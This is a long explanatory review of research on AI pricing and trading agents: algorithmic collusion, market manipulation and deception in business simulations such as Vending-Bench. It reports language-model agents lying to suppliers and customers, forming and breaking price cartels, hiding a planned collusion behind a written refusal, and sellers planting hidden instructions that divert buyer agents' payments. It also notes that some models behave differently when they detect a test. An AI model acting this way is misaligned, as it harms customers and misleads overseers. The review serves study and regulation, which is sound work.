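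The agent trained against the price-copying rival learned to keep prices high because the rival matched every cut one period later. The rival never cut first, so the agent never learned how to respond to a cut. When two copies of this agent compete, each acts as if the other would retaliate, but neither would. If one lowers its price from 2.00 to 1.80, its profit for that period rises from 0.333 to 0.421. The increase is 0.39 of the Nash profit, which is exactly the gain that Tran and Yu measured, because the other copy did not retaliate.

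The cheating rival cut its price by 10 to 25% in about half the periods. The agent trained against it learned to match these cuts because doing so was profitable in the next period. When two copies of that agent met, each matched the other's cuts, which made the high price enforceable, although the training had not rewarded enforcement as such. The two kinds of pair look the same if you compare only their prices and profits.

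This kind of enforcement was unreliable. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the cheating rival nine times, and only four of the resulting pairs enforced a high price. Three others charged high prices that a seller could profitably undercut, and in the last two the copies drove each other into a price war. With only nine runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. In the pairs that held a high price, cuts of 5% or less were profitable even though the rival matched them, while cuts of 20% lost money.

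A costly price war would have stopped the rival from cheating for ten periods, but none of the language models learned to wage one without help. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to the rival's cheating. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience. This matches the broader pattern in the results, in which agents learned what their rivals rewarded as long as they were already likely to try it.

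Tran and Yu also tested nine language models that had instructions but no special training. Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts, matching them almost exactly, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It was the only proprietary model in this part of the test and ran at a high reasoning setting, so stronger models may be better at enforcing high prices, though one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

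The results also weaken the earlier evidence from price movements. Tran and Yu told another model, gpt-oss-20b, to consider only the current period, which gave it no reason to punish its rival, but its prices still followed the rival's in the way Fish and colleagues had observed. The agents' writing was also weak evidence, since several open models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated.

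### The case that the collusion is an artefact

Researchers use several terms for high prices that nobody enforces. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a common distinction between "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment, and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

A Q-learner could fail in this way if it tries a low price early in its training, when its rival happens to be trying an even lower one. The low price earns little, so the agent gives it a low value in its table. As the agent experiments less, it stops returning to that price and never finds out that the cut would now be profitable. If the same thing happens to its rival, both prices stay high without either agent threatening the other.

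*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which algorithms reached high prices even though they stored too little information about the past to punish competitors or threaten to. Those algorithms had a limited ability to explore, and they did not reach high prices with their full computing capacity.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso make the most detailed case against the original interpretation. They stopped the learning in their 1,024 pairs of agents and tested the trained agents. When they forced one agent to *raise* its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 pairs, much as it did when the other agent undercut it, even though a cartel member has no obvious reason to punish a rival for charging more.

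In 914 pairs, the two agents ended up in the same pattern of prices from all 225 possible starting points. They would have returned to that pattern after any disturbance, so their gradual return to high prices after a price cut is not a sign of forgiveness.

The most damaging result is that the agents kept prices high because they never tried more profitable ways to cheat. A price cut that lasts one period usually loses money, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan for cheating against each rival, which could involve many price changes, and found that it raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained for as long as Calvano and colleagues had, the gain was still 10.4%.

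The agents' behaviour also depended on the partner they had trained with. On a price index where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, the original pairs scored 0.67, but the score fell to 0.13 when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different pairs. They also put each agent against a program that would keep its price high but punish any undercut forever, and 77% of the agents undercut it within four periods.

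Both teams found that a one-period price cut loses money, but they disagree about whether that is enough to call Q-learners genuine enforcers, as Tran and Yu do. In economic theory it isn't, because a threat must make every form of cheating unprofitable, and Tran and Yu acknowledge that their test covers only one-period cuts. But to find the best plan, a real seller would have to know how its rival reacts in all 225 situations. A shop that tried one lower price for a week and lost money might well give up, and the high price would survive even though a perfect strategist could find a profitable way to cheat.

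Language models also produce their own artefacts. Tran and Yu multiplied every price in the game by ten, as if the market had switched currencies. This shouldn't change how collusive the outcome is, but it did in six of seven tests with open models. Some of these agents were reacting more to the size of the numbers in the prompt than to the market. The copies that settled on 2.00 had also chosen a round number, exactly twice their cost.

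The artefact explanation is therefore strong for Q-learners and for most of the language models that researchers have tested directly. It doesn't account for GPT-5.2, which matched price cuts, or for the four of nine trained pairs that enforced their high prices. Nobody has run such a test on the German petrol stations.

### Why the reason for a high price matters

Keppo and colleagues reply that high prices harm buyers whatever goes on inside the agents, and that a regulator should look at prices because nobody can reliably read an LLM agent's motives. They are clearly right about the harm. Tran and Yu's two kinds of high-priced pair both charge 2.00, which is 36% above the Nash price, so buyers pay the same inflated price even though only one kind would punish cheating.

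Why prices are high affects which remedy a regulator should choose. If sellers keep prices high because rivals would punish a cut, the remedy has to weaken that threat. Hiding or delaying information about competitors' prices would make cuts harder to notice, and in Keppo and colleagues' experiment, unequal access to that information reduced the price increase from 22% to 7%. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, similarly restricted the use of competitors' private data. A shopping platform could also direct more customers to the cheapest seller, so that undercutting is profitable even if rivals retaliate.

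Those measures would do little about two agents that charge 2.00 and ignore each other. There is no threat to weaken, and hiding prices from an agent that doesn't react to them changes nothing. It would be more useful to require firms to test lower prices occasionally, or to check whether an agent's behaviour changes when the currency does. New competitors would also help a lot, because they could undercut the existing sellers and keep the profit.

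Replacing one of the Q-learners breaks the arrangement, as the mixed pairs showed, but the improvement may not last if the agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues gave their agents new partners, the profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. A regulator relying on this remedy would have to keep replacing agents.

The legal position also depends on why prices are high. The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. Under this definition, only the pair of agents that matches price cuts is colluding. A ban on punishing rivals would miss the pair that ignores cuts. A ban on high prices would cover both pairs, but a court would have to decide what the competitive price should have been.

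High prices that only look like collusion might disappear without regulation. An agent that misses 17.5% of its possible profit is a poor product, and its owner has a reason to replace it with one that finds the profitable price cut. But better agents could also learn to punish rivals for cutting prices. The only model in the test that did so without special instructions or training was also one of the most capable. Progress in AI may therefore remove accidental high prices but leave those that agents can sustain through punishment.

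### What field data would have to show

More records of high prices won't show whether pricing agents collude, because high prices are expected under either explanation. Researchers would need to know which software each seller uses, what information the software receives and when the seller last changed it. They would also need data on costs and sales to estimate the Nash price and to tell a collusive price increase from one caused by a more expensive delivery.

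The most informative data would come from price changes that the sellers' own software hadn't chosen. A large online marketplace could pick products at random, pay one seller of each to cut its price for a few days, and compare the rivals' prices with those in similar markets without a paid cut. If the rivals cut their prices by more than a seller maximising its current profit would, and the first seller lost money before counting the marketplace's payment, that would be evidence that the rivals were enforcing the high price. If they barely reacted and the first seller made more money, the high price had probably survived only because nobody had tried to undercut it.

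The marketplace should also test price increases, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's agents responded to increases and cuts in nearly the same way. Some of the cuts should last for weeks, since a rival might ignore a brief sale but punish a lasting one. Software changes would provide further evidence. If prices fall when one seller switches models and then slowly rise again, the old price probably depended on that particular pair of agents.

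When researchers can't copy a deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest either testing it in a simulated replica of its market or comparing forced price cuts across similar real markets, which gives less precise results. A replica is cheaper and harms no one, but an agent that has learned to react to one competitor may behave differently with a simulated one.

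## Whether trading agents learn to manipulate or weaken the market they trade in

While collusion among sellers leads to customers being overcharged, traders that collude make the price less accurate for everyone who uses it to decide what to buy, what to sell and how much to lend. Informed traders can weaken a market by trading less on what they know, so that the price reflects less of that information. They can also manipulate the market by pushing the price away from the asset's value and then selling to traders who follow the move.

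### How private information gets into a price

Economists usually study holding back with a model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. An asset has a value v, measured here as the distance from its usual level. A few informed traders learn v and place orders. Noise traders also place orders, for reasons that have nothing to do with v, such as needing cash. A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of these trades, sees only the sum of all the orders. A large total could mean good news or just a noise trader buying a lot, so the market maker raises the price in proportion:

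price = λ × total orders

Here λ is the price impact of one unit. An informed trader earns (v − price) on each unit it buys. A bigger order earns that margin on more units but also raises the price, which shrinks the margin for this trader and every other informed trader. The loss to the other traders is an externality, which a trader acting alone ignores.

Tran and Yu work out the case of two informed traders when noise orders vary as much as the asset's value does. They measure aggression by intensity, the size of a trader's order per unit of v. In competition each trader's intensity is 0.71. A cartel would choose 0.53 each and earn 9/8 of the competitive profit. When v is 1, price impact stays at its competitive level of 0.47 and noise orders average out to zero, the results are:

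| Two informed traders | Order | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete (each) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.236 |
| Both hold back as a cartel (each) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.265 |
| One cheats: the trader that cheats | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.298 |
| One cheats: the trader that does not | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.199 |

The price moves two-thirds of the way to the asset's true value under competition, but only half of the way under the cartel. If the market maker notices the change and adjusts, price impact rises to 0.50 and the cartel's maximum gain shrinks to about 6%. Noise traders then pay for that gain through a slightly worse price on every trade.

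This cartel is harder to police than the one between the two sellers at 5.5, because neither trader sees the other's orders. The cheat in the table adds 0.27 to the total, while noise traders typically add or subtract about 1, so a trader that sees a surprisingly high price can't tell whether its partner cheated or a noise trader happened to buy.

### A price that works as an alarm

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replace the informed traders with Q-learning agents. They also add investors who ignore news and simply buy when the price is below its usual level and sell when it is above, roughly as some pension funds and chart-followers do. When there are many such investors, the market maker mostly balances buyers against sellers and does little to estimate v. Informed traders can then trade heavily, and the price tracks their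 orders closely.

Each agent remembered the last price and the last value, saw the current value, and chose among 15 order sizes. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs in each market until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade per second, that would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years, but funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones.

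When there was little noise and many investors ignored news, the agents reached about 0.75 on the profit index, where 1 is a perfect cartel. They gained only about 10%, because even a perfect cartel of two would have gained just 12.5%.

The agents did this by using the last price as an alarm. If the price had moved only moderately in response to the news, both agents placed cautious orders. If it had moved too far, both traded aggressively for a period or two, which hurt them both. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding surprise noise orders. A surprise of 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect on average. Surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off aggressive trading, and the reaction was about equally strong each time, as you would expect from an alarm that is either on or off. When the researchers forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one period, it made extra money in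 that period, but both agents lost money in the next. In the most convincing test, the researchers deleted the last price from the agents' memory, and the extra profit disappeared.

The agents arrived at this arrangement through trial and error, not by reasoning. Early in training, when orders were mostly random, aggressive orders earned the most. As the agents experimented less, both kept trading aggressively, their profits fell, and so did the estimated value of aggressive orders. Eventually cautious orders looked better after a moderate price move. Two cautious agents produce another moderate price move, so that situation kept recurring and its estimated value rose. After a large move, aggressive orders still looked best, so the aggressive trading that acts as punishment is left over from the earlier phase.

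### Bold orders that agents give up too soon

In a very noisy market the alarm is useless because noise traders cause most of the price moves. The agents still earned about as much as in the quiet market, but for a different reason.

Q-learning agents can learn to avoid large orders because of bad luck. When noise traders happen to buy at the same time as an agent, the price rises against it and a large order loses heavily. The agent lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops using it, so it never learns that the loss was unusual. After a lucky large order, the agent keeps using that order size until the estimate comes back down, so only the underestimates last. Small orders suffer less from bad luck and are more likely to stay in use. When both agents end up with small orders, they earn collusive profits without any threat of retaliation.

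When Dou and colleagues forced one agent to trade more aggressively in this market, it earned more and its rival didn't react. They call the first route "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Collusive profits are high when noise is very low or very high, and lowest in between. When few investors ignore news, only the second route appears, however low the noise is. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, so agents can't infer enough about each other's orders from the price to detect a rival trading more aggressively.

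Both routes make prices less accurate and reduce liquidity, and both effects get worse the more the agents collude. The two-trader table implies that at a profit index of 0.75, the price reflects roughly 58% of the news instead of 67%. In the quiet market, the two agents earned about 54 each per period, and the investors who ignored news lost about 108. Informed traders would have taken about 98 from those investors even in fair competition, so collusion added only about 10. In the noisy market, those investors lost 88 and noise traders lost 20.

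Both forms of collusion weakened as the number of informed traders grew, although in the market with little noise trading the decline began only from four traders upward. Limiting what agents can remember would disable the price trigger that sustains one form, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning bias behind the other.

### What happens when one trader cheats

Tran and Yu tested whether traders punish cheating, as they did for pricing agents, by copying a running market and forcing one trader in the copy to cheat. Their Q-learning traders had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel trading intensity, though their profits had risen only about 46% of the way. When one trader cheated, the other never reacted, and the cheater gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Fear of punishment did not cause the traders' restraint, because agents that cared only about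 the current period, and so had no future punishment to fear, held back even more.

Tran and Yu blame the same learning bias that Dou and colleagues found. The bias disappeared when the agents also updated their estimates for orders they hadn't placed, using what those orders would have earned. Dou and colleagues point out that such updates need an accurate model of the market, which traders rarely have.

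With a tenth of the noise, rivals did respond a little, but cheating was still profitable. This probably doesn't conflict with the alarm that Dou and colleagues found in quiet markets, because the market Tran and Yu describe lacks investors who ignore news, and Dou and colleagues prove that no alarm can sustain collusion without enough of those investors. The dispute is then about which market is more realistic. Dou and colleagues have in mind options and futures that are about to expire, which many buyers use as hedges and will hold to the end.

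Language models did worse than either kind of Q-learner. In 24 tests where LLM traders could see each other's orders, Tran and Yu found no punishment unless the prompt asked for it. Most models without reasoning hardly adjusted their orders to the amount of noise in the market, which makes measures of collusion meaningless. One small model, trained against copies of itself, learned to order exactly the asset's value, an intensity of 1. This earned cartel profits in a market with twice the noise, where the cartel intensity is 1.06, but the model placed the same orders when it was the only informed trader. With ordinary noise, an intensity of 1 would be far more aggressive than competition. GPT-5.5, the most capable model they tested in trading, placed orders at almost exactly the competitive intensity.

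### Pushing a price up to sell at the top

Holding back makes a market duller, but the same three economists find in a second project that agents can also learn the opposite strategy, which makes a market more volatile. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank's forum, summarises both projects. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) covers the second, which Knowledge at Wharton presented to a wider audience in October 2026 in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*.

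The new market contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. It also has arbitrageurs, who would normally trade against a mispriced asset but can do so only to a limited extent. Informed speculators can exploit both the feedback trading and the limits on arbitrage.

In a made-up example, an asset is worth 100, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1. Two speculators buy 5 units each at an average of 105, which takes the price to 110. The rise attracts trend-followers, who buy 5 units and take the price to 115. The speculators then sell all 10 units at an average of 110, which brings the price down to 105. They make 50, or 30 after trading costs of 1 per unit each way. The trend-followers paid an average of 112.5 for something worth 100. If the trend-followers had bought only 2 units, the speculators would have just covered their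 costs. Dou likewise finds that agents converge on this behaviour when feedback trading is strong.

Dou gives two reasons why it is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. First, once the price reaches 115, each speculator wants to sell before the other, because in the example the first to sell 5 units gets an average price of 112.5 and the second gets 107.5. By then, neither wants to follow the plan they both favored at the start. Second, punishment is weak, because if one speculator doesn't join in the buying, no large bubble forms and the other has little profit left to take away.

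Planning helps because the first purchase looks like a mistake, since the speculators pay 105 for something worth 100 and profit only after others have reacted. The agents in the first study mainly reacted to what had worked before. Goldstein describes the new ones as having extra structure that lets them anticipate how events will develop. In simulations, these agents found the scheme without communicating and sustained it with a more elaborate version of the price alarm. In the example Goldstein shows, good news raises an asset's value, and the agents push the price well above the new value, then sell, bringing the price back down towards it. The simpler agents didn't do this.

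Goldstein (2026), in slides for the same forum, calls the last stage a crash-like reversal. Real news starts the movement, but the agents make it larger and add a fall that the news didn't justify, so this is endogenous risk in Danielsson and Shin's sense. A single illustrative path shows the pattern but not how large it would be in a real market, where trend-followers who kept losing money might stop following trends.

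Speculators can also attack a price that is already weak, but selling is profitable only if enough of them sell together. In *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, Yang (2024) finds that Q-learning agents may coordinate on such attacks better than people do, especially when the asset's true value is uncertain. As a remedy, Yang proposes giving traders more accurate private information. In Danielsson and Uthemann's run-or-stay game, however, better information did not change the point at which runs became a danger, and it meant that either everyone ran or no one did. Whether the remedy works therefore seems to depend heavily on how the traders make decisions.

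### Manipulation that nobody asked for

In an earlier study, from 2020, Takanobu Mizuta trained a trading program in a simulated market using a genetic algorithm, which keeps the most profitable strategies and varies them. The program learned manipulation as its best strategy, although Mizuta had not programmed it to manipulate prices.

The program could find this only because its own orders moved the simulated price. An agent trained only on past prices never encounters that effect. Training in a realistic simulation is otherwise safer because the agent learns how its own orders affect prices, but this also teaches it that it can push prices.

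Markets of language-model traders can also produce bubbles. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) changed the size of those bubbles considerably by changing the agents' prompts. A bubble is manipulation only if someone inflates it to profit from the people who follow, and the law has difficulty with that question of intent.

The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids trades that move a share's price if their purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. The US ban on spoofing covers orders that a trader places intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. An owner who told an agent to maximise profit may have had no such purpose, and an agent's table of estimated values doesn't contain one. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation depends less on purpose. Trades likely to give misleading signals about a price can count as manipulation, although a trader may defend them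 by showing legitimate reasons.

Goldstein argues that regulators look for communication or intent because they believe people can hardly coordinate without either. If agents can, this approach will miss their coordination. It could also flag agents that send incriminating messages but don't enforce any agreement. When Tran and Yu let traders running on one model send each other a message every period, about four in five messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened another and none reacted when a partner cheated.

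Dropping the intent requirement could catch legitimate traders, because a fund that buys on good news and sells when the price overshoots leaves much the same record as a manipulator. For agents, an investigator could instead run a copy of the agent in a simulated market where nobody follows trends, which may be a better test than searching for a state of mind. If the copy no longer buys once the price exceeds the asset's value, the original purchase was worthwhile only because of how other investors were expected to react, which is close to what "purpose" means in the statute. The test should work particularly well on planning agents, which choose actions by predicting their later effects. Owners would also find it harder to plead ignorance if they had seen such a result and left the agent running.

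### What trading records could reveal

All of the evidence that AI agents learn to collude or manipulate in financial markets comes from models and simulations. Goldstein says that market data can't yet settle the question because researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms. He also thinks the simulations are more reliable than laboratory experiments on people, because an agent doesn't know whether it is in a laboratory. That is true of a Q-learning agent, but some language models change their behaviour when they detect a test. Even an agent that behaves the same way outside the simulation may face a very different market there, with more than two informed traders, some of them human. In his slides, Goldstein mentions early theoretical work suggesting that people may keep an advantage over AI traders in many cases.

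Trading records have exposed collusion before. Dou and colleagues cite 1994 work by William Christie and Paul Schultz, who noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting many shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The pattern was visible in public quotes, so finding it didn't require knowing what the dealers intended.

Holding back is harder to detect because the evidence is orders that traders didn't place. But researchers could tell the two routes to collusion apart by how agents respond to noise and to unexplained price jumps. If agents watch the price for signs that others have stopped holding back, more noise should weaken their collusion, and an unexplained jump should set off a short burst of aggressive trading. If they have a learning bias, more noise should strengthen the collusion, and a jump should not set off such a burst. Researchers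 could test this using index funds that must trade on known dates, which cause price jumps unrelated to news. They would need records that identify each account and the type of software behind it, along with an estimate of what the informed traders knew.

One sign of manipulation would be prices that overshoot after news and then reverse, with the same accounts buying early and selling near the top. The timing of orders helps distinguish manipulators, whose purchases help cause the rise, from trend-followers, who buy after it has begun. The pattern should also be stronger in shares that attract many trend-followers.

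Knowing when firms adopted new trading agents would help researchers answer both questions. Dou and colleagues note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. Researchers could compare prices and liquidity before and after such a product is introduced, or before and after a large trading firm replaces its software. If firms adopt new agents when markets are already changing, researchers would also need to compare the results with similar shares or firms without the new software.

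## Whether rewards for sales and profit teach agents to deceive

A Q-learning trader can mislead others only through its orders, but an agent built on a language model can also lie in words. It can promise a customer a refund and never send it, or tell a supplier about a cheaper quote that doesn't exist. Some researchers have trained models on customers' choices to see whether the models become less honest, while others have had already trained models run simulated businesses.

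### Training on customers' choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. A model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked one. They then trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred and the reasoning the model had written before that pitch. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. They repeated the experiment with campaign speeches and social media posts. Every prompt told the model to stay faithful to its source, which was a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article.

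The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading content. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
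| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The 14% rise is from about 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 27. When El and Zou ran the check three times on the untrained model's pitches, it flagged 18, 26 and 26, so the increase could easily be noise. Qwen's social media posts are much better evidence, because the number flagged rose from about 17 to 49 and repeated checks gave nearly the same results.

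A speech or post counts as "disinformation" only if it adds numbers that the source doesn't contain, which is a cruder test than the word suggests. One flagged post gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78, an error that could as easily come from carelessness as from deception. The sales check requires more judgement. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 examples, but that sample is too small to estimate how many misleading pitches the check misses.

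Most of the gains probably didn't come from deception. Even if every flagged pitch by the trained Llama model had been certain to win, instead of winning half the time, deception would explain only 1.3 points of the model's 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, it explains at most 2.4 points of the 7.5-point gain for Qwen's posts. Unless the checks missed a lot, a seller could discard the flagged messages and keep most of the advantage. Llama's posts also became more popular while the share with unsupported numbers fell.

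El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. Every trained model again beat its untrained version. Misrepresentation in sales rose in all four combinations of model and training method, but unsupported numbers in social media posts fell in three of the four. Real people also chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, though they could not check whether the claims were true.

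The comparison with untrained models does not show how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself and how much from customers' preferences. Comparison with a model trained on pitches picked at random would help to separate the two effects.

### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a language model runs a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Some early models made a profit in most runs, but all of them sometimes failed, for example by losing track of their orders.

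Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since made it harder. According to Epoch AI, it added adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It is scored only on its final bank balance and, according to BusinessDay, is told to do whatever it takes to maximise it.

Agents have become much better at making money on Vending-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 made about $8,000 in early 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra made the most, at $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235.

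Some of the agents lied to their suppliers. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 told one supplier it bought "exclusively from you" while ordering from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. In September's tests, all three new models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed on, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

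Customers also did badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) lists lying about refunds among the habits of earlier Claude models. Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 across six competitive runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

It's harder to tell whether lying raised profits. Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers and customers, and it earned much less than Opus 4.7, which had bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. False quotes may explain part of the gap in earnings. But Opus 4.8 also left its machine mostly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, and honesty requires neither.

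### Agents that agree on prices

In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money. A profile titled *Andon Labs* quotes a prompt, used in tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

Arena agents can propose prices to their rivals, unlike most pricing agents in earlier experiments. Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into an agreement to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.8 agreed to a similar proposal and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

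Agents can break the price agreements they make. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a July game in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others accepted, it charged $2.14. Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so undercutting is very profitable. If three sellers split 90 sales at $2.15, each earns $19.50. A seller that cuts its price by one cent and takes all 90 earns $57.60. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

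Some agents tried to provide the enforcement that their price agreements lacked. Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against rivals that stopped charging the agreed price. Tran and Yu never saw such threats when they let trading agents exchange messages.

In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 started every cartel in five games. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails, and a larger share of them dealt with coordination.

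The written record can mislead in either direction. Fable 5 described price-fixing as illegal and unethical, then later in the same run considered presenting it as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 refused one cartel in writing while privately planning to match its rivals' prices, so a regulator who read only the emails would have counted this as a refusal.

Collusion didn't guarantee success, as Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. None of the models colluded in September's four games, and GPT-6 Sol won three of them. That is encouraging, but four games with three models are too few to show that the problem has gone away, particularly as all three still deceived suppliers.

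### Shops with real money

Project Vend, Anthropic's small real shop, had almost the opposite problem. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) says the first phase lost money because the agent's mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. Results improved in the second phase, but it introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles all at once, so nobody can say which changes helped.

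Journalists in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom also took advantage of an AI shopkeeper, talking it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). So an agent that runs a shop doesn't inevitably cheat its customers. But these shops differ from the simulated ones in their models, instructions and customers, and real customers can push back in ways that simulated ones may not.

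Newer agents have had little chance to cheat real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents start businesses and sell to the public. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece. All 15 lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. The rules required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours, which ruled out some of the cheating seen in the simulations. With so few customers, the test can't yet show how the agents would behave once their businesses depended on customers.

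### Buyers' agents that take the first offer

Sellers learn from what buyers reward, so the buyers' agents matter too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which some agents bought meals or building work for customers and others sold for businesses. A buyer's agent searched for suitable businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid for one. It was told to meet all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

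The buyers' agents took the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and some never waited for a second one. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although the advantage was only about 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 in the market for contractors. The order of businesses in the search results had little effect on the leading models.

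In a made-up example, two restaurants compete for 1,000 orders and earn $5 on each, and buyers' agents take the first offer 90% of the time. If the restaurants reply equally fast, each gets 500 orders. If one buys a faster system and the other spends the same money on better ingredients, the faster one gets 900 orders and earns $2,000 more than it would with 500, while the other gets 100. If both buy the faster system, each gets 500 orders again, and the money they spent hasn't improved the food.

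Bansal and colleagues used identical businesses to test search order. If they also used them to test offers, an agent lost nothing by taking the first one, and it might have waited if later offers could be better. But other results suggest that taking the first offer harms customers. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers think early offers from unsuitable businesses are part of the reason.

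They also let sellers lie. Some invented awards and reviews, and others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest seller. These models are now old, and newer ones may well compare offers more carefully. But a seller's agent that learns from its sales will probably still learn to lie only if the lies work on buyers.

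### What reputation could change

These experiments arguably leave out what keeps most businesses honest, since the agents must maximise one number and a cheated customer can't warn anyone. But the risk of losing customers doesn't always make honesty more profitable. Suppose a customer's future visits are worth $9 to a shop today. Refusing a $3 refund is profitable on average if fewer than a third of cheated customers leave. It is also profitable when the shop is about to close, because there are no future visits to lose. Vending-Bench has a fixed end date, so even a perfect reputation system would deter cheating less towards the end of the year.

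*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models firms that use a language model and lose reputation or are fined when it makes mistakes. Fewer mistakes mean lower costs, which let a firm take business from its rivals. Competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit. This supports the optimists, but only for mistakes that hurt the firm, and a seller isn't hurt when a customer never learns that a phone case isn't silicone.

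The experiments barely test whether reputation restrains agents. El and Zou's customers see each pitch once, and Bansal and colleagues' agents don't learn from past dealings. Vending-Bench comes closer, because agents can return to the same supplier and report one another for unfair behaviour. In one run, Opus 4.8 declined to collude because collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". In another, it considered the reporting tool and colluded anyway. Andon Labs thinks Opus 4.8's refusals came from fear of consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave ethical reasons. Reputation might restrain an agent like Opus 4.8, but only where the agent expects someone to notice what it does.

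### Separating competition from the prompt

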